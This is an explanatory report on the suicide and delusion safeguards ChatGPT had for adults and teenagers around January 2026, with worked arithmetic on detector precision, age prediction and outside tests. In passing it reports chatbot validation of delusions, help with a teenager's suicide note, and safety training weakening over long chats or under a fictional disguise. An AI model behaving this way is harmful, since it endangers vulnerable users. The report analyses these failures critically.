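Making a plan is the closest match to OpenAI's category. If 1.8 percent of ChatGPT's users made a suicide plan at some point in the year, as American adults do, and each wrote about it to ChatGPT in a little over four different weeks, about 0.15 percent of users would show up in any given week. So OpenAI's estimate is roughly what one might expect if ChatGPT's users were much like everybody else. But it would also fit a more troubled group who mentioned their plans less often, or a healthier group who mentioned them more often. The estimate therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT attracts or creates unusual numbers of suicidal people.

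The gap is wider for delusions. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because people prone to delusional thinking were among the most vulnerable to constant validation. Studies suggest that such people could make up 5 to 15 percent of the population. Among 800 million users, that would be 40 to 120 million people, roughly 70 to 200 times the number OpenAI estimated were showing signs of psychosis or mania.

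Both figures could be right. OpenAI was counting people who seemed to be in an emergency that week, and the clinicians were talking about people who might be drawn into one. Delusional ideas are much more common than psychotic disorders, and most people prone to them will use ChatGPT without trouble. But the larger group matters when designing safeguards. Most of these people aren't in a crisis, so OpenAI cannot find them by searching for signs of one. A chatbot that doesn't flatter anyone's delusions would protect them without OpenAI having to identify them.

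### The arithmetic of rare cases

OpenAI can at least try to detect people who are already in a crisis, but this is difficult because they are so few among so many users. The following example illustrates the problem using OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent and an invented detector.

Out of 800 million users, 1.2 million are at risk. The detector catches 90 percent of them, or 1.08 million people, and misses 120,000. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 798.8 million users, which produces about 8 million false alarms. Only about one in eight of the roughly 9 million flags is correct.

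Statisticians call the share of at-risk people caught the detector's recall, and the share of flags that are right its precision. If p is the share of users at risk, r the recall and f the share of other users wrongly flagged, then:

precision = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

With p at 0.0015, r at 0.9 and f at 0.01, precision is 12 percent. Raising recall to 100 percent would lift precision only to 13 percent. Precision is low mainly because of f, the false-alarm rate, which would have to fall below about 0.14 percent before most flags were right.

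OpenAI could get fewer false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the detector flags anyone, but the detector would then miss more people in a fragile state. The next table shows this trade-off for four settings of an imaginary detector, including the one above.

| Setting | At-risk users caught | Other users wrongly flagged | At-risk users missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
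| Very loose | 97% | 5% | 36,000 | 39.9 million | 3% |
| As in the example | 90% | 1% | 120,000 | 8.0 million | 12% |
| Strict | 70% | 0.1% | 360,000 | 799,000 | 51% |
| Very strict | 50% | 0.01% | 600,000 | 80,000 | 88% |

OpenAI acknowledged this trade-off in a footnote to its October estimates: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The principle is right, but the comparison overstates the difficulty, because OpenAI estimates that explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent are 15 times as common as that disease.

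The best setting depends on what happens after a flag. If ChatGPT only offers a crisis line's number, 8 million false alarms a week are tolerable. They would affect one user in a hundred, and some of those people would be grieving or worried about a friend, so the number might still help them. Sending the police to 8 million homes would be a disaster. Even having staff read every flagged chat would be a big undertaking. At five minutes each, 9 million flags a week would occupy nearly 19,000 full-time staff. A company can use a loose setting for gentle responses and a strict one for drastic responses.

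Missed cases are serious because there may be no one else to notice them. Gonzalez-Alvarez and colleagues found that in Germany, 53.8 percent of adults who had ever attempted suicide reported no contact with a hospital, crisis line or the police in connection with their latest attempt. Some people in that position may tell a chatbot what they have told nobody else.

The example understates the problem of false alarms because it counts them per user, while software often judges one message at a time. At 25 messages a week, a 1 percent false-alarm rate per message would wrongly flag about 22 percent of users each week, if the errors were independent. Keeping the weekly total to 1 percent of users would require a rate of about 0.04 percent per message.

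Finding people at risk is also much easier than predicting who will die. Altman roughly estimated that 1,500 users die by suicide each week. Even if all of them were among the 1.2 million who showed explicit signs, only about one in 800 people with those signs would have died. The signs are a good reason to offer someone help, even though they predict death very poorly.

But OpenAI can consider more than one flag when it judges whether a user is at risk. In the example, one flag raises the chance from 0.15 percent to 12 percent, and a second, independent flag would raise it to 92 percent. Real flags are seldom independent, since a novelist may set off the detector with every chapter. But earlier conversations can help distinguish a novelist from someone in danger. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Platformer in October 2025 that he wanted future models to use their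 memory of past conversations for this kind of context. Users who send a single ambiguous message are the hardest to identify. Adam Raine should have been among the easiest, if the complaint is right that his account collected 377 flags in seven months.

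## What protections did every user have in January 2026?

In January 2026, an adult who told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts would normally have received a sympathetic reply with a crisis line number and no instructions for self-harm. OpenAI had added or rebuilt most of the safeguards behind that reply since August 2025. None of them could alert an adult's friends or family, and OpenAI probably did not call the police when the user was the only person in danger.

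| Safeguard | In place since | What it did for an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Training on self-harm | Early 2023 | Taught the model to withhold instructions and respond supportively |
| Crisis-line referrals | By August 2025 | Pointed the user to a service for their country |
| Classifiers on answers | By August 2025 | Blocked answers that broke safety rules |
| Human review | By August 2025 | Covered threats to other people, and could lead to a ban or a police referral |
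| Break reminders | August 2025 | Suggested a pause during a long session |
| Safe completions | August 2025 | Let the model answer the harmless part of a risky request |
| Routing | September 2025 | Passed sensitive messages to a model that OpenAI considered safer |
| Retraining with clinicians | October 2025 | Taught the default model to recognize distress, delusions and emotional reliance |
| New Model Spec rules | October 2025 | Extended the written rules to delusions, mania and isolation |

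"By August 2025" means the safeguard appears in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which OpenAI published on 26 August, the day Adam Raine's parents sued the company. Some safeguards may be much older.

OpenAI calls its approach "defense in depth". A harmful answer has to get past several safeguards, so no single one has to be perfect. If three safeguards each missed one harmful answer in ten, and their errors were independent, only one in a thousand would reach the user. In practice, several safeguards can miss the same harmful answer. A disguise like Adam Raine's fictional character may get past both the model and the software that checks its answers.

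### Which model wrote the reply

Suppose an adult on the free plan, after an hour of chatting about work, writes that they no longer want to live and asks how to hurt themselves. GPT-5.2 Instant would have written the reply. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes*, GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025 in Instant and Thinking versions, with a Pro version for difficult questions. The same day, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on the free plan and Go, its low-cost plan, to the Thinking model for some questions. Free users could still choose Thinking from a menu, but someone in a crisis is unlikely to do that.

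When Altman defended ChatGPT's guardrails in his reply to Musk, paying users could also choose older models, including GPT-4o, the model at the center of the lawsuits. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but restored it for all paying users on 12 August. On 29 January, nine days after Altman's reply, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. In the same notice, it explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The model was removed on 13 February, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, though software developers could still use it in their own products.

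In the January notice, OpenAI said only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That would be about 800,000 people if OpenAI meant weekly users, and fewer if it meant daily ones. But only paying users could choose GPT-4o, so the share among them must have been higher. Those who still chose it may also have included an unusually high number of people with a strong attachment to the chatbot, since its warmth was one reason OpenAI brought it back.

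OpenAI was making the newer models warmer too. From 19 December, users could turn ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm up or down in their settings. On 22 January, two days after Altman's post, OpenAI made the default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, more conversational. Warmth isn't the same as sycophancy, and a cold reply could also do harm.

A subscriber who confided in GPT-4o might not get all their replies from it. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". It said it chose reasoning models because, in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to trick.

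Later that month OpenAI began testing this routing, and some GPT-4o users objected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a statement, which the software developer Willison (2025) reposted on his blog. Turley said the system worked message by message and each switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked", so a user who didn't ask might not know that the model had changed.

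On 3 October, OpenAI switched these messages to GPT-5 Instant, which it had retrained to deal with distress and considered as good as GPT-5 Thinking on such questions and quicker to reply. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, sensitive parts of a conversation went to GPT-5 Instant whenever the user had selected a non-reasoning model or Auto, the setting that picks a model automatically. This included GPT-4o, which is a non-reasoning model. Someone could therefore chat with GPT-4o all evening, get one reply from GPT-5 Instant after mentioning suicide, and then return to GPT-4o.

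This arrangement probably still applied in January. OpenAI's release notes since then do not mention ending it, and the 11 December change concerned harder questions from free and Go users, not distress. A newer Instant model had probably taken over from GPT-5 Instant by January, but OpenAI did not say so explicitly.

Routing gives patchy protection even when it works as intended, because GPT-4o still answers any sensitive message the software fails to detect. Routing is also poorly suited to delusions that grow slowly, because the user may never send a message that looks like an emergency. OpenAI could protect such users more reliably by withdrawing the model, as it did in February.

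### What OpenAI trained the model to do

Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language instead. In reply to the message above, GPT-5.2 Instant should have acknowledged the user's feelings, declined to explain methods of self-harm, and steered the user towards help. This training is the most important safeguard because it affects every reply, including replies to people no detector has flagged.

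With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a training method called safe completions. A model trained this way tries to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, rather than either answering in full or refusing. It may give a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail. If someone asks how people harm themselves, the model could discuss why people do it and how they recover without describing any technique. In September 2025, OpenAI made this the standard style of refusal in the Model Spec.

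This has an advantage for a distressed person, because a flat refusal can feel like rejection and ends the conversation just when the user has admitted something difficult. But the model has to judge which part of an answer is safe, and that can depend on facts it doesn't have. A general answer that is harmless to a student may be useful to someone who has already made a plan. Several harmless answers can also add up to a harmful one, especially if the user spreads the questions over different chats.

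When a user expressed suicidal intent, the model was also supposed to name a source of help. ChatGPT referred people in the United States to 988, the national suicide and crisis line, and people in the United Kingdom to Samaritans, a helpline charity. Elsewhere it referred them to findahelpline.com, a directory of services. OpenAI said this logic was "built into model behavior", so the referral depended on the model responding as trained. In August 2025, the company also planned to offer one-click access to emergency services. By late October it said it had expanded access to crisis hotlines, but it did not mention the one-click feature.

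A referral leaves the hardest step to the user, who has to stop typing and contact a stranger. Some people will do that, but repeating a referral doesn't escalate the response, and someone who has ignored a hotline number 20 times probably needs a different kind of help.

Until October 2025, OpenAI's safeguards focused on acute self-harm. In August, the company acknowledged that if a user who had not slept for two nights felt invincible and said they could drive around the clock, ChatGPT might not recognize the danger and could "subtly reinforce" the idea by responding with curiosity. This gap was significant because several of the people in the lawsuits had delusions.

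On 27 October, OpenAI extended the self-harm section of the Model Spec to cover signs of delusions and mania. In the new examples, the model acknowledges a user's feelings without endorsing false beliefs. OpenAI also told its models to pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. A new section, "Respect real-world ties", discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. It also covers loneliness and relationship advice.

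The new section has root authority, the highest level in the Model Spec, so neither a company that builds a product on the model nor an individual user can override it. It applies even when someone treats ChatGPT as a companion, and it would also apply to a persona like "Harry", the therapist that Sophie Rottenberg created with a prompt.

However, the Model Spec describes intended behavior, and a new rule does not change how a model responds until OpenAI trains the model to follow it. OpenAI did some of this training first, releasing the retrained GPT-5 Instant on 3 October, more than three weeks before it published the new rules. It described the rules as making "longstanding goals more explicit".

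### How clinicians shaped the replies

The October update came from OpenAI's work with mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) connects the update to the company's plan, announced at GPT-5's launch, to improve its tests and the model's safety in emotional conversations.

OpenAI's guides to the signs of each problem also described good and bad answers, so that the company could train the model to give good ones and measure how often it gave bad ones. OpenAI then asked outside experts to review its definitions and policies. Next, it post-trained the model, which means adjusting the behavior of a model that has already learned to write from a huge body of text. Finally, the company checked whether the changes had worked and started again where they had not.

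More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed over several months. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practiced in 60 countries. Some answered sample messages with ideal replies that OpenAI could train the model to imitate. Others analyzed the model's replies, rated the safety of replies from different models, or gave general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies.

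OpenAI's count of 170 experts includes anyone who did at least one of these jobs, even someone who only gave general advice, so the number sounds more impressive than it is. OpenAI also did not explain how it turned each kind of contribution into training. A separate group, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, advises the company on matters such as how to define well-being, but OpenAI makes the decisions.

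Two sample replies that OpenAI published show what it was aiming for. In the first, a user says they prefer talking to AI to talking to people. The model thanks them but explains that its role is to add to what they get from people, not replace it. In the second, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The model tells them that no aircraft can do that. It suggests slow breathing and naming objects in the room, and recommends contacting a doctor, a trusted friend or the 988 line.

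Both replies are far better than agreeing with the user. But both end with a question that invites another message, even though the first is meant to discourage reliance on the chatbot. The second tells the user that they are "paying very close attention", which someone with a persecutory delusion could take as praise for their search for evidence. Keeping a terrified person talking may be right when the alternative is leaving them alone, but not every clinician would agree.

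The clinicians disagreed fairly often. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time, which OpenAI described as fair reliability. If half the replies were desirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50 percent of the time, so the clinicians' rate was only about halfway between chance and full agreement. If one verdict was much more common than the other, chance would explain even more of their agreement.

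This disagreement supports Altman's claim that the problem is hard, at least for replies in the middle of the range, because a developer can't train a model to match expert opinion exactly if the experts differ. The disagreement is much less relevant to the worst replies in the lawsuits, because psychiatrists would almost certainly agree that a chatbot shouldn't help a 16-year-old with a suicide note.

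The clinicians worked on GPT-5 Instant, which GPT-5.1 replaced as the default in November. GPT-5.2 followed in December. OpenAI presumably reused its guides and training examples, and it had promised to test future models for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide. But a new model may not behave like the old one, so the clinicians' approval of the October version is only indirect evidence about GPT-5.2.

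### Blocked answers and break reminders

OpenAI runs classifiers on ChatGPT's answers and automatically blocks any they flag as going against the model's safety training. It applies stronger protections to minors and to people who haven't logged in. It blocks images of self-harm for everyone.

The software in the Raine complaint did a different job, scoring Adam's own messages. A classifier that checks answers can keep ChatGPT from making a user's trouble worse, but it doesn't bring in another person or change what the user does next.

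OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that these classifiers had let some harmful content through, usually because they had rated it as less serious than it was. The company was adjusting the scores at which a block takes effect. If it set them too low, ChatGPT might block an ordinary, kind reply to someone grieving for a friend who died by suicide.

The user in the example had also been chatting for an hour, so they might have seen a break reminder, a feature OpenAI introduced on 4 August 2025. After a note that the user has been chatting for a while, the message reads, "is this a good time for a break?" (Kumar, 2025, *ChatGPT will soon remind you to take a break*). OpenAI did not commit to a fixed interval and said it would keep adjusting when the reminders appeared (9to5Mac, 2025, *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use*).

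Safety researchers at OpenAI had suggested break reminders earlier, after the company's study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked heavy use to worse outcomes, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI didn't act on the suggestion for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. Doubts about the study were a poor reason to wait, because a reminder that is easy to add and easy to dismiss doesn't need strong evidence behind it.

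The reminder is unlikely to help much, because it responds to the length of a session rather than to what the user is saying, and it leaves the decision to stop to someone who may have nobody else to talk to. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it did not measure success by time spent but did pay attention to whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly. That measure does not distinguish a lonely person who returns every night from a satisfied customer.

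Long conversations also weakened the other safeguards. A model might give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicide and then, many messages later, produce an answer that breaks the rules. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of the safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows, and later reported progress. The problem matters because the people most at risk in the lawsuits had some of the longest conversations.

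### When a person read the conversation

OpenAI treated threats to other people differently from threats to oneself. It said in August 2025 that when its systems detected a user planning to harm others, they passed the conversation to a small team of reviewers. The reviewers could ban the user's account, and if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI might refer the case to the police.

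OpenAI said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement" because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private.

The policy most likely still held in January 2026, because accounts from before and after that month make the same distinction between danger to others and self-harm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, again mentioned notifying the police only about danger to others. For users at risk of self-harm, it described crisis resources, encouragement to contact professionals or loved ones, and, in the most serious cases, advice to seek emergency help. It did not repeat the explicit statement about self-harm cases, so an unannounced exception is possible.

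Even without false alarms, there are good reasons to keep the police out of most self-harm cases. People may stop confiding in a chatbot that could send officers to their door. An encounter with the police can also go terribly wrong, as it did for Alex Taylor. These are not arguments against involving a trained reviewer or a trusted friend, which would be much gentler.

The two kinds of danger can also overlap. Stein-Erik Soelberg was a danger to both his mother and himself. A user like him may describe himself as the victim and never announce a plan, so a system that looks for planned violence could miss him.

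According to the more detailed April account, automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then read the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behavior. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI wrote that it notifies the police of an "imminent and credible risk" to others, and that it may do so even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time. In August 2025 it had said only that it "may" refer an imminent threat. OpenAI published the April account two months after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, whose perpetrator it had banned without alerting the police. The account may therefore describe a more active policy than the one in force in January.

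How well this worked depended on how many people read the chats. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, apparently the investigation that the Observer and Tortoise ran in Britain in autumn 2026, describes "a tiny group" that could not keep up with millions of messages. It opens with Sarah, who "used to feel like she read people's diaries for a living". The past tense suggests that she had already left the work, so her experience may date from before or after January 2026. The investigation is evidence of a serious shortage of reviewers, but it does not show how large the backlog was on the day Altman posted.

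The basic problem is plausible at any date, because reading every flagged chat would take many staff. A small team could keep up only if software first discarded nearly all of the chats, and the software would inevitably discard some real emergencies too.

### What an adult did not have

In January 2026, adults could not ask OpenAI to alert someone if they seemed to be in danger. Parents who had linked their account to a teenager's could already receive such alerts about the teenager. In August 2025, OpenAI had said it was considering two options for adults: one-click messages to friends or family, and letting ChatGPT contact a chosen person in severe cases. A week later, when it set out its plans for the next 120 days, it listed trusted contacts among its priorities. It promised only to launch as many improvements as possible by the end of the year, and trusted contacts were not ready by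 then.

OpenAI released Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026, three and a half months after Altman's post. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works.

1. The user names one adult in their settings. That person has a week to accept the invitation, and either of them can end the arrangement later.
2. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact directly and suggests ways to start the conversation.
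3. A small team of trained people reviews the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short email, text message or notification in the app. It says that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in, but it includes no details or transcripts of the chat.

This design avoids several of the problems with calling the police. The user has agreed to it in advance, the reviewers can filter out false alarms, and the user knows the person who gets in touch. It also partly answers the complaint of Rottenberg's mother that a user could tell a chatbot about a crisis and it would alert nobody.

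Its main weakness is that people have to sign up. Someone hiding suicidal thoughts from their family may not want anyone alerted, and someone very isolated may have nobody to name. The one-hour target could also be hard to meet if many people enroll. If 1 percent of the roughly 1.2 million people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week had enrolled, the reviewers would face about 70 cases an hour around the clock, not counting false alarms.

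ChatGPT also lacked a dedicated way to carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. A user could write about suicide on Monday, open a new chat on Thursday, and ask a question that looked innocent without Monday's context. OpenAI was researching this problem in August 2025 and announced a solution, called safety summaries, on 14 May 2026.

A safety summary is a short factual note about something in an earlier conversation that could matter in a dangerous situation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes it. If the user later says something that raises a serious concern, ChatGPT can use the note to respond more cautiously, for instance by withholding details it would give other people. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Mental health experts advised on when to create a note, how much past context to include and how long it should influence replies, according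 to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, but did not say how long. A short period protects privacy and prevents one bad night from affecting a user's chats for months, but the notes may expire while a crisis is still going on. A note can also be wrong, which could make ChatGPT overcautious with someone who was only writing a novel.

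OpenAI may have started using parts of this system before announcing them, since its April account already mentioned better recognition of warning signs across conversations, but there is no sign that the system was running in January. ChatGPT did have an ordinary memory feature by then, which helps it personalize its replies. On 15 January, five days before Altman's post, OpenAI improved that feature for Plus and Pro subscribers so it could more reliably find details from their past chats when they asked.

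## What extra protections did teenagers have?

In January 2026, ChatGPT limited sensitive content for users who had said they were under 18, and OpenAI could alert a parent when a teenager seemed to be in serious danger. The alert mattered more for a suicidal teenager, but OpenAI could send one only if the parent and teenager had both agreed to link their accounts. OpenAI was also starting to use a system called age prediction to look for teenagers who had registered as adults. It announced the system on 20 January, the day Altman replied to Musk.

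| The teenager's account | Limits on sensitive content | Alerts to a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a parent's account | On, unless the parent turned them off | On, unless the parent opted out |
| Registered as under 18, but not linked | On | None |
| Registered as an adult's | Only if age prediction had reached the account and classed it as under 18 | None |

Every teenager also had the safeguards that adults had, including crisis-line referrals and a model trained to withhold self-harm instructions.

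### Parental controls

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent invites the teenager, who accepts, or the teenager invites the parent. The parent can then manage some of the teenager's settings from their own account.

Linking accounts turned on the content limits, which reduced graphic material, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. Only parents could switch these limits off. They could also set hours when ChatGPT would not work, and disable voice mode, image generation, memory or the use of the teenager's chats for training.

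Quiet hours were probably the most useful of these settings for a teenager in distress, because they could end late-night conversations that a break reminder only interrupts. The benefit of turning off memory was less clear. It would stop ChatGPT from saving intimate details to bring up later, but it could also remove context that might help the model recognize a crisis.

The alerts worked in three steps:

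1. Software looked for signs that a teenager might be thinking about self-harm.
2. A small team of specially trained people reviewed what it found.
3. If they saw signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacted the parent by email, text message and phone notification.

Parents could not read the chat. OpenAI promised to share only what a parent would need to keep the teenager safe. It admitted that it would sometimes raise false alarms, but thought it "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. That is surely right in most families, where a false alarm leads to an awkward conversation. In a violent home, an alert could put the teenager in more danger, a risk the launch post did not discuss.

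OpenAI was less clear about what it would do if it could not reach a parent. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published on 16 September, it said it might involve the police in a rare emergency. At the launch two weeks later, it was still "working on the right process" for doing so. For adults, by contrast, it had said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

The main weakness of parental controls is that both the parent and the teenager have to agree to them. Parents have little reason to send an invitation if they don't know their child confides in ChatGPT, and a teenager who uses it because they can't talk to their parents has a good reason to decline. Some teenagers would accept, and Adam Raine, by his parents' account, had tried to get his mother to notice an injury. But the alerts were least likely to reach families in which parents and children rarely talked.

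A teenager could also unlink the accounts later. OpenAI would tell the parent, but the alerts would stop. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a 2026 help page, says a teenager can link with only one parent or guardian at a time.

OpenAI had consulted the media watchdog Common Sense Media, whose head of AI programs, Robbie Torney, called the controls "a good starting point" in a statement for the launch. The organization later became the main outside tester of these features.

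### The under-18 principles

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec. The principles are based on four commitments. OpenAI would prioritize teenagers' safety, point them towards offline support, treat them as teenagers, and be open about how it wants its models to act. OpenAI restated these commitments in August 2026, and *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) lists them.

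In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom when these conflict. For adults it favors freedom, and tries to let them use ChatGPT as they like "within the bounds of safety". So the model should refuse some requests from a 15-year-old that it would grant a 30-year-old, such as a request for violent role play.

By August 2026, the principles also contained specific rules, and Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) quotes several. With a user under 18, the model should not bring up the idea that it is the user's friend, suggest that it has personal feelings for them, or claim to be conscious. It should not play a character in a sexual or violent scene, even a non-graphic one. It also should not help a minor hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver, which is close to what the Raines allege ChatGPT did. OpenAI had updated the principles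 by then, so some of this wording may be newer than Altman's post.

### Age prediction on 20 January

These rules don't protect a 14-year-old whom ChatGPT treats as an adult. Before it introduced age prediction, OpenAI relied mainly on the age people gave when they signed up, so a child could get the adult version by entering an earlier birth year.

Age prediction uses a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's 20 January announcement, *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), lists four kinds of signal: the account's age, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use over time, and the owner's stated age. For example, the model might detect a teenager who registered as a 20-year-old because the account is inactive during school hours. The list, which may be incomplete, does not include what users talk about, but OpenAI's help page *Age prediction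 in ChatGPT*, from autumn 2026, includes "general topics you talk about".

When the model classified an account as under 18, ChatGPT applied the same kinds of content limits as on a linked teen account. The announcement also listed depictions of self-harm among the content ChatGPT would reduce. If the age estimate was uncertain or there was too little information, ChatGPT was supposed to default to the under-18 version.

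Adults the system misclassified as teenagers could regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company. By autumn 2026, Persona could ask for a government ID in addition to the selfie or instead of it, depending on the country. OpenAI promised on its help page that Persona would delete the images within seven days and that OpenAI would never receive them.

There is no equivalent remedy when a teenager is mistaken for an adult. The teenager has no reason to report it, and their parents may not know.

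Age prediction could change what ChatGPT wrote to a suicidal teenager, but it did not tell anyone that the teenager was in trouble. If the system correctly identified a 15-year-old who had never linked accounts with a parent, OpenAI still had no parent to alert. The September 2025 plan had mentioned "potentially involving law enforcement" for such users in rare cases, but the January announcement did not repeat this.

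The rollout was under way but far from complete when Altman wrote his reply. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI said in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it was in the "early stages" of rolling out the model. A day later, Storyboard18's *OpenAI to launch ChatGPT ‘adult mode’ in early 2026* (2025) reported that OpenAI was still testing it. Both could be true if OpenAI was trying the model on a limited number of accounts. In its January announcement, OpenAI extended the model to ChatGPT's consumer plans and mentioned learning from "the initial rollout", but did not say what share of accounts was covered or when the rollout would finish.

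OpenAI's age prediction rollout did not initially include the European Union, although Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) called it global and linked it to OpenAI's plan to allow adult content. OpenAI said EU users would get age prediction "in the coming weeks" to allow for regional requirements. In May, OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) still said it would come to the EU "soon". For at least three months after Altman's post, ChatGPT therefore had no age prediction to identify EU teenagers who lied about their age.

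### Minors taken for adults, and adults for minors

OpenAI did not publish an error rate with its announcement. The best available figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, summarized by The Decoder and in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. According to the report, the system misclassified minors as adults about 12 percent of the time, and ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18. At that rate, about 12 million minors a week would get an adult's version of ChatGPT.

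The 12 million figure is rough, and the 12 percent may describe a different version of the system from the one OpenAI launched on 20 January. The error rate also depends on which minors were counted. Someone who registers as a 15-year-old gets the teen protections anyway, so the system is mainly useful for minors who lie about their age. If half of all minors gave their true age and the system classified all of them correctly, an overall error rate of 12 percent would mean that it missed 24 percent of the rest.

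The opposite error, treating adults as teenagers, is harder to quantify. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were getting stuck in teen mode and were worried about giving up their privacy to get out. If ChatGPT had 700 million adult users and the system wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, 7 million people would have to choose between taking a selfie to prove their age and using the teen version.

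Still, minors are statistically much easier to find than people in a crisis because there are far more of them. About one user in eight is a minor, while OpenAI estimates that fewer than one in 600 show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If the system catches 88 percent of minors and wrongly flags 1 percent of adults, it flags 88 million minors and 7 million adults, so about 93 percent of its flags are correct. For the hypothetical crisis detector with the same false-alarm rate, the figure was 12 percent. Even if age prediction wrongly flagged 5 percent of adults, about 72 percent of its flags would be correct.

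OpenAI said it would treat uncertain cases as teenagers, and it could have caught more minors by doing so more often. An error rate of 12 percent suggests either that the system was often confident and wrong, or that OpenAI did not count many accounts as uncertain. A stricter setting would have annoyed more adults, but adults in teen mode can still use ChatGPT for nearly everything and can appeal. It therefore seems reasonable to misclassify several adults to keep one minor out of the adult version.

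### Later tests of the alerts

The tests closest in time to Altman's post came from Common Sense Media in autumn 2025. In October, it rated ChatGPT a high risk for teenagers. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), which it published on 14 November, rated four chatbots, including ChatGPT, an unacceptable risk for that purpose, but noted that they had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide.

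Its much larger assessment of 7 October 2026 covered ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had launched on 18 August. ChatGPT for Teens consists of settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for accounts it believes belong to people aged 13 to 17. It is not a separate app or model. The testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, and concluded that nobody under 18 should use ChatGPT for now.

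The most alarming result was that no parent's account received an alert during the tests, although parental alerts had existed since September 2025. The testers created more than a dozen new accounts with teenage ages and linked each one to a parent's account. They then posed as four invented teenagers: one who was suicidal, one who was harming herself, and two who had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were explicit from the first few exchanges.

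OpenAI objected that the testers had not waited long enough. It told Common Sense Media that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, and only then added this requirement to a help article. In a statement quoted by ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company said "the bulk of their testing" might have ended before the controls were active. Tom Siegel, who led the tests, answered in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts had been linked for longer than the required time and still produced no alerts.

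OpenAI's objection weakens the test considerably, because alerts that aren't active yet cannot fail in the way the testers described. Common Sense Media should have said exactly how many accounts had passed the three-hour mark and how serious the conversations on them were. But the delay is itself a flaw, because a worried parent might link accounts on the same evening a child seems to be in trouble. Until October 2026, OpenAI's help page didn't warn parents that the alerts wouldn't work immediately.

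The two eating-disorder characters are also not evidence about January, when the alerts covered only self-harm and suicide. OpenAI announced on 13 July 2026 that it had added alerts for teenagers whose accounts it bans over violence, and it introduced alerts for eating disorders only on 10 September.

Accounts that the testers used for weeks provide better evidence, because a three-hour activation delay can't explain much there. Before the August launch, the testers sent 990 prompts from one linked account registered to a 13-year-old. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of these called for a crisis resource. The parent received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. The activation period might explain the three-hour wait, but it is too short to explain the three-day one.

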